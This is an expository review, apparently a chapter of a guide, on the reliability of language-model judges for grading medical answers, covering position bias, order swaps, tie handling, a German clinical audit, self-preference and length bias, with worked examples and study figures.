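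Pan and colleagues tested what language-model judges do when the criteria conflict and the prompt doesn't specify which matters more. The questions were simple, such as comparing numbers or converting units. In 400 gradings of pairs of answers on which the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner 176 times, and 119 of those verdicts came with no explanation of the trade-off. When instructed to withhold a verdict in such cases, it never named a winner.

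Even with an explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 gradings of real chatbot answers where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model followed the rule in all 16 cases, but its own criterion scores showed no conflict.

Pan and colleagues recommend having the judge score the criteria and a program apply the rule, and recording any trade-off that someone adds later. The judge's own verdict is still worth collecting as a check. If the judge passes answer A after giving it 1 for safety, the program's rejection should stand. If the judge fails an answer with high scores throughout, the answer may have a problem the rubric doesn't cover, such as a dangerous dose of paracetamol. In medicine, it is safer to treat that answer as a fail until a clinician has read it, and to add the missing criterion if the judge was right.

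## Comparing two answers and correcting for position bias

Researchers can give the judge both answers and ask which is better, instead of scoring each answer and combining the scores. This format is prone to position bias, meaning the judge's choice may depend on which answer comes first in the prompt.

### When a comparison helps

Comparing two answers directly helps most when they are close in quality, because a judge that gives whole-number scores often gives both the same score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used pairs of general chatbot answers in which one was known to be better, and had models score each answer from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 35%.

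GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate when it compared the answers directly. Its best result was 90.5%, against 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama was less accurate when comparing (74.2% against 79.3%), probably because a judge needs to be fairly capable to keep track of two answers at once.

Scoring and comparing can also favour different answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models both score and compare general chatbot answers. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the two methods agreed on 46% to 78% of pairs, depending on the judge. When one model wrote all the answers, they agreed on at most 42%. Tied scores probably explain part of this, but anyone picking the best of several similar answers may get a different winner from each method.

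A comparison can't show whether either answer is good enough. Suppose one reply tells the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine, and another says the same but adds a warning to watch for black stools. A good judge should prefer the reply with the warning, yet a patient who followed it could still have a serious bleed. Win rates have the same weakness, since a model can beat another on 80% of questions while both give dangerous advice. Each answer therefore needs its own safety check, whichever one wins.

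The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly as models are added. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, compared each model only with a fixed reference model. With ten models, this would take nine comparisons per question instead of 45. Checking for position bias doubles either number.

### Measuring position bias with an order swap

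Position bias resembles the order effects that Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found inside rubrics, but here the answers themselves change places.

The usual test for position bias is an order swap, in which the judge sees the same two answers twice, in reverse order the second time. A program then has to match each verdict to the original answer, because a judge that picks "the first answer" both times has chosen a different answer each time.

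Suppose a judge grades 100 pairs, each with one answer from model A and one from model B, in both orders:

| Judge's behaviour | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A twice | A | A | 40 |
| Chooses B twice | B | B | 30 |
| Chooses whichever comes first | A | B | 25 |
| Chooses whichever comes second | B | A | 5 |

A wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first (40 + 25) and 45% when it comes second (40 + 5), so a researcher who tested only one order would conclude that whichever answer came first was better.

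In the example, 30% of verdicts are unstable. The judge also leans toward the answer shown first, which wins 120 of the 200 judgments, or 60%, 10 points more than it would with an unbiased judge. These are separate measures, because a judge can be unstable without leaning either way. If 15 pairs had gone to whichever answer came first and 15 to whichever came second, 30% of verdicts would still be unstable, but the answer shown first would win exactly half the time.

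Judging in only one order can't separate quality from position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show this with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. In a simplified version of their model, the difference in quality contributes an amount q in both orders. Position adds b when A comes first and subtracts b when A comes second. If a judge picks A with a probability of 80% when A is first and 40% when it is second, then:

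q + b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

q − b = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

Solving the two equations gives q = 0.49 and b = 0.90, so position matters more than quality for this pair. Without the position effect, the judge would choose A 62% of the time. With only the first equation, any q and b that sum to 1.39 would fit.

Some verdicts change by chance, so a careful test also repeats the grading with the answers in their original order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models as judges and 100 pairs of non-medical answers. The models always generated the most likely next piece of text, which removes most of the randomness. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of the 100, depending on the judge. Repetition alone would therefore have missed this inconsistency.

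### What to do about unstable verdicts

The common remedies give different results in the example of 100 pairs:

| Remedy | Judgments per pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the order at random | 1 | A wins about 55%, usually between 50% and 60% |
| Average the two orders | 2 | A wins 55% |
| Count only stable verdicts | 2 | A wins 40 of 70, or 57% |
| Turn unstable verdicts into ties | 2 | A wins 40, B wins 30, and 30 are ties |

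Randomizing the order of the two answers is the remedy that needs the least computation. It removes the average advantage of either position, and the chance variation becomes small with thousands of questions. But individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before, and there is no way to tell which 30 of the 100 would have changed if the answers had been swapped. That may be acceptable for ranking two models, but not for choosing which answer to show a particular patient.

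Averaging gives each answer half a win when the two verdicts conflict. Counting conflicts as ties gives the same win rate if a tie is worth half a win, but it also shows how much of the result is uncertain. Reporting 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties is more informative than reporting a 55% win rate, which could also come from a judge whose two verdicts always agreed.

Counting only stable verdicts makes A's lead look larger because it drops the pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. In a comparison of several models, it would also drop different questions from each match, so the win rates would no longer be based on the same questions.

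Some evidence supports dropping these verdicts. In the main experiment by Shaik and colleagues, which used 534 pairs, the judges picked the correct answer in 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of unstable ones. Accuracy on unstable pairs has to be 50% when averaged over both orders, because one of the two verdicts is always wrong. The judges were still wrong on 31% to 40% of stable pairs, so an answer that wins in both orders isn't necessarily better.

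#### Averaging before choosing a winner

If a program has access to the judge's probabilities, it can average them across both orders instead of averaging the verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict, which would normally mean a tie. But A's average probability is 65%, so A wins, because its lead in one order is larger than B's lead in the other.

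Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which could call either answer better or declare a tie. Averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on one set of chatbot answers and from 57.5% to 78.1% on another. Every pair in the accuracy test had a known winner and a tie counted as half right, so methods that produced fewer ties had an advantage. Averaging first also increased the squared error on both sets, because naming the wrong winner adds more error than declaring a tie. In medicine, declaring a tie and sending both answers to a clinician may be more useful than picking a narrow winner.

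#### Whether to offer a tie

The prompt can also let the judge declare a tie itself. Without this option, we can't tell from the results how many pairs were equally good. If a judge chooses A in 60 of 100 pairs, A might be better in all 60, or A might be better in 30 and B in 20, with the other 50 being ties, of which the judge gave 30 to A and 20 to B. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that we can't distinguish these cases from forced choices alone.

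Wang and colleagues found that Llama was slightly more accurate with two options than with three or five (74.2%, 73.2% and 70.0% on one set). But again, a tie could never be the right answer in this test. For medical answers, it makes sense to offer two kinds of tie, "equally good" and "equally bad", because only the equally good answers would be acceptable to give to a patient.

#### Predicting which verdicts will change

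Judging only the doubtful pairs twice would save money. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the second verdict would differ from the first, using the judge's internal activity (the numbers inside the model just before it gives its first verdict). The classifier's AUC was between 0.62 and 0.85, depending on the judge. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUC of a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its verdicts, its first choice and the answers' lengths. The method requires access to the model's internals, which closed models don't provide, and the researchers didn't test how much money it would save. For now, judging every pair twice is safer.

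### A test on patients' questions

Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, used order swaps on answers to questions that people had typed into a health chatbot. They compared four pairs of models on 100 questions each. (Their published prompt asks for at most three sentences, so the answers are "long-form" mainly in contrast to multiple choice.)

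GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each pair of answers on all six criteria in a single call. They could choose either answer, a tie ("equally good") or neither ("equally bad"). Each judge graded every pair three times with the answers in each order, and the researchers took the majority verdict for each order.

About 4% of verdicts varied when the judges repeated the same order. Swapping the answers changed 811 of 4,800 majority verdicts, or 17%, even though the prompt told the judges to avoid position bias. The number of changes depended on the criterion:

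| Criterion | GPT-4o, changes out of 400 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changes out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 72 | 76 |
| Helpfulness | 77 | 63 |
| Risk of harm | 54 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 88 | 52 |
| Efficiency | 103 | 181 |
| Demographic bias | 0 | 7 |

Efficiency was the least stable criterion for both judges. On this criterion, the better answer is the one that is accurate without leaving out relevant facts or adding unnecessary ones, so an answer can do well on one part and badly on another. The researchers had merged two criteria into this one on doctors' advice. This may have made grading simpler for the doctors but harder for the judges, since a judge could focus on missing facts when the answers were in one order and on unnecessary facts when they were swapped. The low figures for demographic bias are not very informative, because hardly any answers showed it.

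The prompt also contains a contradiction that could affect the harm verdicts. Under the harm criterion, the judge has to identify which answer "poses a higher risk of causing harm", but under the output instructions it has to write "response_a" if response A is better. For the warfarin question, a judge could therefore name answer A because it is more dangerous or answer B because it is better. Asking which answer is safer would be clearer.

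Hosseini and colleagues turned conflicting verdicts into ties, or into "neither" for harm and demographic bias. The two judges agreed on 71% of the resulting verdicts (kappa = 0.55), and their disagreements were then resolved in the same way. A tie in the final results could therefore mean that the answers were equally good, that the order had changed a verdict, or that the judges disagreed. Recording these cases separately would have taken no extra work.

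The doctors' comparisons are a weak standard. Two of three doctors, specialists in radiology or pathology, judged each set of 100 pairs. They gave the same verdict on correctness in 36% to 49% of cases, compared with 25% to 42% expected by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5% to 7% of all verdicts. More often, one doctor picked a winner and the other called the answers equally good or equally bad. The hardest part of comparing medical answers may be deciding when a difference is large enough to matter.

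Verdicts on medical summaries are similarly unstable. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries from five datasets and found that the order affected an average of 24.8% of verdicts. The figures were 12% and 16% for summaries of patients' questions, but 26% to 36% for summaries of medical answers and dialogues, which are longer and more complex.

A summary counted as the winner only if GPT-4 chose it in both orders; otherwise the pair counted as a tie. These order-dependent ties matched the experts' majority decision 63% of the time on average, compared with 49% for the other verdicts. The experts' decisions were ties in almost half of all pairs, so a tie would often have matched by chance, and only about 60 pairs were order-dependent. The higher agreement is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4's choice tends to change with the order when the summaries are equally good.

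### How much judges differ

Position bias varies greatly between models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. They measured the bias as the distance between 50% and the share of judgments won by one position, which would be 10 percentage points in the 100-pair example.

| Judge | Lean, in percentage points |
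|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer and larger models do not always have less position bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 had far more than its smaller version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, but both had a repeatability above 0.95 (where 1 is perfect).

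A model with little lean toward either position can still give unstable verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no lean in this test, but in the study by Feng and colleagues, its verdict changed in 7% of pairs with a clear difference in quality and in 25% of pairs with similar quality. If the model behaved similarly in both studies, the changes must have gone in both directions.

A model's position bias can also vary by task. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no clear lean. Most of the others favoured the second version, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), on political science questions, reports that one model's verdicts changed in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second statement in the first study but hardly at all in the other. Repeating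 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so chance explains little of these changes.

Small tests can exaggerate the differences between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17. In the much larger test by Norman and colleagues, the two models had almost the same position bias (4.7 and 5.0 points). A published figure is therefore a poor substitute for swapping the answer order on the medical questions the judge will grade.

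#### Closely matched answers

Similar answers make verdicts much less stable. Feng and colleagues gave 13 judges two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easier set, six models of different ability wrote the answers. In the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose for every judge:

| Judge | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
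| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Average of all 13 judges | 15% | 41% |

Some of these changes would have happened without a swap, because the judges ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. The measure also counts a change from a winner to a tie. Still, the increase is large, and when the researchers retested one judge with another model's answers in place of the harder set, the result barely changed.

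People were inconsistent too, in 15% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones. However, different people judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between raters and don't directly measure human position bias.

If two answers are equally good, the judge should ideally return a tie in both orders. Position bias matters most when someone compares two strong medical models, or picks the best of several answers from one model, because most of the pairs will then be close and a result from a single order would depend heavily on position.

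#### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning has mixed effects on position bias. The reasoning models that Norman and colleagues tested generally showed less bias than small, cheap models. They had predicted a bias below 5 points for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, but only Gemini's was that low. When Feng and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, they reported a minor improvement in the consistency of its verdicts.

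Wang and colleagues found that asking an ordinary model for a short explanation first can make severe position bias more common. The explanation tends to commit the model to one side, so its verdict becomes nearly certain. If the answers are swapped, the model may write a different explanation and become just as certain of the other answer. Averaging the probabilities then helps little, because they no longer show that the choice was difficult. Even so, explanations raised Llama's accuracy at comparing answers from 68.6% to 74.2% on one set, while GPT-4o's fell from 90.5% to 88.6%.

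A fixed standard may help more than extra reasoning. Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by about a sixth. Without the rubric, the judge may have used different criteria for different pairs. The warfarin checklist would serve the same purpose, since "advises against taking ibuprofen" means the same thing whichever answer comes first. None of these measures removed the need to swap the order of the answers.

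### The German audit

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested position bias along with most of the other problems a medical judge can have. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. It used six open-weight judges, which a hospital can run on its own computers, and four sets of German texts from one university hospital:

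| Texts | Format | Experts' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | single-answer scoring, seven criteria | 2,695 ratings |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | single-answer scoring, ten criteria | 3,990 ratings |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | pairwise comparison, five criteria | 700 ratings |
| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer results and recommendations to patients | pass-or-fail check for serious errors | two oncologists checked every section |

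The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of Qwen3-235B (one of them a reasoning model), Qwen3-Next-80B, MedGemma-27B and Magistral-Small. The researchers tried four setups. The first used a basic prompt containing only the rubric that the experts had used. The second added detailed rules from the experts' training, and the third added example judgments. The fourth gave the basic prompt to three judges and took their majority vote.

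#### Unstable comparisons and a lean towards model-written text

Swapping the order of the two discharge summaries changed 17% of the Qwen reasoning model's verdicts, the lowest rate of any model, and 34% of MedGemma's, the highest. MedGemma's medical training evidently didn't prevent position bias. The reasoning version of Qwen gave more stable verdicts than the ordinary version but wasn't significantly more accurate.

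All the judges agreed with the experts less often when the human-written summary came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%, and Magistral's from 52% to 33%. GPT-OSS's accuracy barely changed, from 50% to 48%, but it disagreed with the experts about half the time in either order.

Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every judge favoured model-written text, because verdicts changed towards the model's summary more often than towards the human's (32% against 2% for MedGemma). But a judge whose verdict changes has chosen each summary once, so the direction of the change depends on which order counts as the original. If the human-written summary came first in the original order, a change towards the model's summary means that the judge chose the first summary both times. That would be position bias, which would fit the fall in accuracy.

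The win rates are better evidence of a lean. Across all criteria, the experts favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with 8.0% ties. GPT-OSS, with examples in its prompt, favoured the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%, with no ties. It still preferred the human-written text overall, but chose the model's more than four times as often as the experts did. (One of the five criteria was "human-written", so these figures don't purely measure which summary was better.)

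#### The weakest format

Agreement with the experts was lowest for pairwise comparison, ranging from 0.20 to 0.50, compared with 0.62 to 0.87 for single-answer scoring and 0.52 to 0.88 for pass-or-fail checks. The study measured agreement with Gwet's coefficients, which correct for chance as kappa does but are less affected by rare labels. The judges' agreement with the experts on which discharge summary was more complete ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, while agreement among the experts was 0.51.

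This doesn't prove that comparison is a worse method, because each format used different texts and the comparisons covered only 35 pairs. The coefficient for most of the single scores also counts near misses as partial agreement, while the one for comparisons doesn't. A fair test would have the same judges grade the same texts in all three formats.

#### Errors on individual criteria

Good overall agreement hid large errors in single-answer scoring. With examples in its prompt, GPT-OSS rated the report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness on a five-point scale. Its average errors on criteria that the study reports for both sets of summaries included:

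| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The accuracy errors are the most worrying, because an inflated score could let a false statement through. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the errors, because the judge scored some criteria too high and others too low. Its usefulness scores were too high for one kind of summary and too low for the other.

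#### Rules, examples and random variation

The detailed rules made single-answer scores less accurate for all six judges. The increase in average error ranged from almost nothing for MedGemma to about a quarter of a point for the Qwen reasoning model. Borisov and colleagues also found that describing every level of a scale didn't help. Pakull and colleagues suggest that long rules override a model's existing understanding of words such as "thorough", whereas examples refine it.

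Examples in the prompt improved every judge's accuracy in pairwise comparison, by 14.2 points for GPT-OSS, and reduced the scoring errors of three judges. In the pass-or-fail check, the share of serious errors caught with examples rose by 16.7 points for Qwen3-Next but fell by 14.8 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B. Rules helped four judges catch more errors but made MedGemma miss more. No type of prompt improved any judge's results in all three formats, and the majority vote brought no clear benefit.

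The researchers ran every judgment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. The most stable judge also depended on the format. The ordinary Qwen models gave the most repeatable scores and preferences, while GPT-OSS was the most repeatable in the pass-or-fail check, where 6.5% of its verdicts differed between seeds, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B. Some verdicts may therefore have changed by chance after an order swap.

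#### Replacing the experts

To see what would happen if a hospital relied on a judge, Pakull and colleagues picked a well-performing judge and prompt for each format and compared its decisions with the experts':

| Decision | Judge | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a criterion | GPT-OSS with examples | 57.2% differed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Winner of a comparison | GPT-OSS with examples | 41.7% differed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
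| Serious error in a patient letter | Qwen3-235B with rules | 10% missed | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% includes ratings that differed by a single point, so it may overstate the problem. The change in winners is harder to dismiss, because the human benchmark for accuracy on the same comparisons was 91%. For the patient letters, Qwen caught 90% of the serious errors but also raised many false alarms, and it had the lowest agreement with the oncologists of any combination of judge and prompt. MedGemma with rules caught only 13%. The researchers chose the judges on the same data they used for this test, so results on new texts could be somewhat worse.

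The audit graded hospital documents, not answers to patients' questions, although the cancer letters were addressed to patients. All the texts came from one hospital, and the researchers ran some of the larger models in a compressed form, which may have affected the models' judgments. They left out closed models because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The stronger judges now available might do better. Every pairwise comparison was between a human-written text and a model-written one, whereas someone choosing between two medical chatbots would be comparing two model-written answers.

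## Preference for a model's own answers, length and style

Swapping the order of two answers can't detect a preference for a particular author or style, because a judge with such a preference will choose the same answer in both orders. The best-known case is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than other judges rate them. It could distort many medical benchmarks, because OpenAI's models are the most common judges and are often among the models being graded.

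### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

If one model knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and another doesn't, the first will write the better answer and, as a judge, should also choose it. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models on maths and code, where answers can be checked for correctness. Stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better.

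A judge that is guessing can also look biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier non-medical experiments, using cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. On one set of chatbot questions, the tiny Qwen 2.5 0.5B gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of being the better ones and equally poor answers from other models a 50.0% chance, so it was guessing. Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave equally poor answers from other models, so about half of its apparent bias was real. Across all the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported.

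### Holding the answer fixed

A simple way to separate bias from quality is to have several judges rank the same answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study from Stanford University, call their measure Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = mean rank from the outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model ranks its own answer higher than the others do. Suppose four models each answer the warfarin question and then rank all four answers:

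| Answer from | Judge W | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Model X | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 − 2 = 0.33 |
| Model Y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 − 2 = 1.33 |
| Model Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Judge W ranks its own answer first but shows no bias, because the other judges also rank that answer first. Judge Z ranks its own answer only third but has a bias of 1, because the other judges all rank that answer last. Counting only how often each judge chose its own answer would make W look biased but not Z.

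With this measure, one judge's ranking of its own answer can change another judge's bias score. Judges W, X and Z all rank X's answer second, but X still gets a bias of 0.33 because judge Y moved its own answer ahead of X's.

### The Stanford study

Ansari and colleagues used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, to both write and judge answers. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each judge then saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the answers without ties, in an order that didn't have to follow the scores.

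With 200 simulated consultations and two smaller tests, the study covers 13,760 judgments. On the physicians' questions, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The rank columns below follow from the biases and win rates that the study reports:

| Model | Mean rank from the other judges | Mean rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus other judges' score |
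|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 1.74 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.66 | 1.44 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.46 | 3.81 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.00 | 6.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

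A model's preference for its own answers is large enough to decide the outcome of a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing answers, while the other judges placed them in the middle of the field.

Claude Opus 5 looks less biased than Sol partly because its maximum possible bias was lower. The other judges gave its answers a mean rank of 2.01, and the best possible rank is 1, so its bias could not have exceeded 1.01. Its measured bias was 0.97.

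Raw scores are a poor test of whether a model prefers its own answers, as the last column shows. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. It probably scores every answer strictly, so the preference is visible only when its scores for its own answers are compared with its scores for competing ones.

#### Removing the rubric or showing the names

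The five criteria might have favoured some models' style, so the researchers also had the judges rank answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. The average bias was 1.26, about the same as with the criteria. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only judge that no longer showed a clear bias.

Showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. Hiding the names therefore does little to prevent this bias. The judges probably respond to something in the text itself, such as its style, its formatting or the kind of evidence it cites.

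The bias also hardly depended on the medical specialty. It ranged from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a spread that could easily have arisen by chance.

#### Simulated consultations

In the consultations, each of the eight models played a clinician, and a separate model, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. The judges saw the first two, four, six or eight turns. The average bias was 0.53 to 0.62 positions, about half that for the physicians' questions, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

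Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations at two turns and the worst at eight. When it judged its own conversations, its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but at every length it ranked them higher than the other judges did.

#### What physicians could add

Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the study came out, so it had no clinical standard for checking the models' rankings. A model might rank its own answer higher because it has correct information the other seven lack, or because it makes the same mistake when writing and judging, such as treating ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin.

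Even without physicians' rankings, we can tell that the judges overrated their own answers on average. The ranks in a correct ranking of eight answers average 4.5, whatever the order. The judges gave their own answers an average rank of 3.43, which is 1.07 positions too high. The other 0.15 of the 1.22 is the side effect that judge X illustrates. Physicians' rankings would show which judges were wrong and whether the outside judges were any better.

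### Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the bias

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even with yes-or-no criteria, which leave less room for taste. They measured how often a judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided its error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 10% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

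They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. On these, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The ratios were often larger for code, and GPT-5's reached 20. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of the code criteria overall, so its ratio of 20 probably compares two small error rates.

On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which graded its own answers more strictly. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Gemma 3 4B also gave the two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 extra points. Most of the other judges raised or lowered their own scores by less than 3 points.

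These HealthBench figures had no clinicians' verdicts as a reference, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five of the judges, one from each model family. They note that this understates self-preference, because every family has a vote in the reference. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault, like item 5 of the warfarin checklist. On the program-checked criteria, comparing two answers directly produced much more self-preference than grading them by checklist.

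#### Some models favour other models' answers

Not every model favours its own answers when judging. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on general chatbot questions, using pairs of answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no preference.

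Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders in 19.3% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a given answer in both orders 42.2% of the time, so it showed an unusual bias against its own answers. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers in the Stanford study. The studies used different questions and methods, but a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

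Yang and colleagues also had the more biased judges choose a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. The judges had scored each answer separately in the baseline, so the reduction may come partly from having them compare answers instead.

### Preference for model-written text

A judge may also favour text written by any language model over text written by people. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The clinic's staff had already replied to each message, and a GPT-4-based bot with access to the patients' records wrote a second reply.

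Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing which were the bot's. They rated the staff's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher only for empathy. Four judges (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) used the same rubric and favoured the bot on all four criteria. These were the total scores out of 20:

| Judge | Bot's replies | Staff's replies |
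|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 |

(GPT-4 is missing from the table because the study contradicts itself. The text describes GPT-4 as favouring the bot, but a figure caption gives it 17.7 for the bot and 19.45 for the staff.)

The Google and Meta judges favoured the bot about as much as GPT-4o did, although none of the replies were their own. Length doesn't explain the preference either, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the staff's 132. Hao and colleagues suggest that the judges were responding to polished, well-structured writing. The clinicians may also have been biased, because they came from the same clinic as the staff. All four judges are now old models, but Pakull and colleagues found a similar preference in newer open-weight judges.

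This kind of bias matters most when a hospital compares a chatbot with its own staff. Using a judge model from a different company than the chatbot won't correct it.

### Length

In the Stanford study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average, after adjusting for which model had written it. In the consultations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 positions. A longer answer may contain more of what a physician needs, so the higher ranking isn't necessarily a bias.

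Grading answers against the wrong questions is a better test of a preference for length. *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 71 human experts as graders of free-text answers. The models gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary, but the experts didn't. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, only the long ones kept their high scores.

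They also changed the judge's internal activity directly, and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of its preference for model-written answers. Neither the judges nor the experts could reliably identify the model-written answers, so the preference didn't depend on recognising the author.

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, found almost no effect of length. Six judges scored the accuracy of 150 answers about rare lymphatic diseases, and the correlation between their scores and answer length ranged from only 0.025 to 0.162. For physicians' scores, the correlation was 0.167. The judges had a reference answer to compare with, which may have reduced the influence of length.

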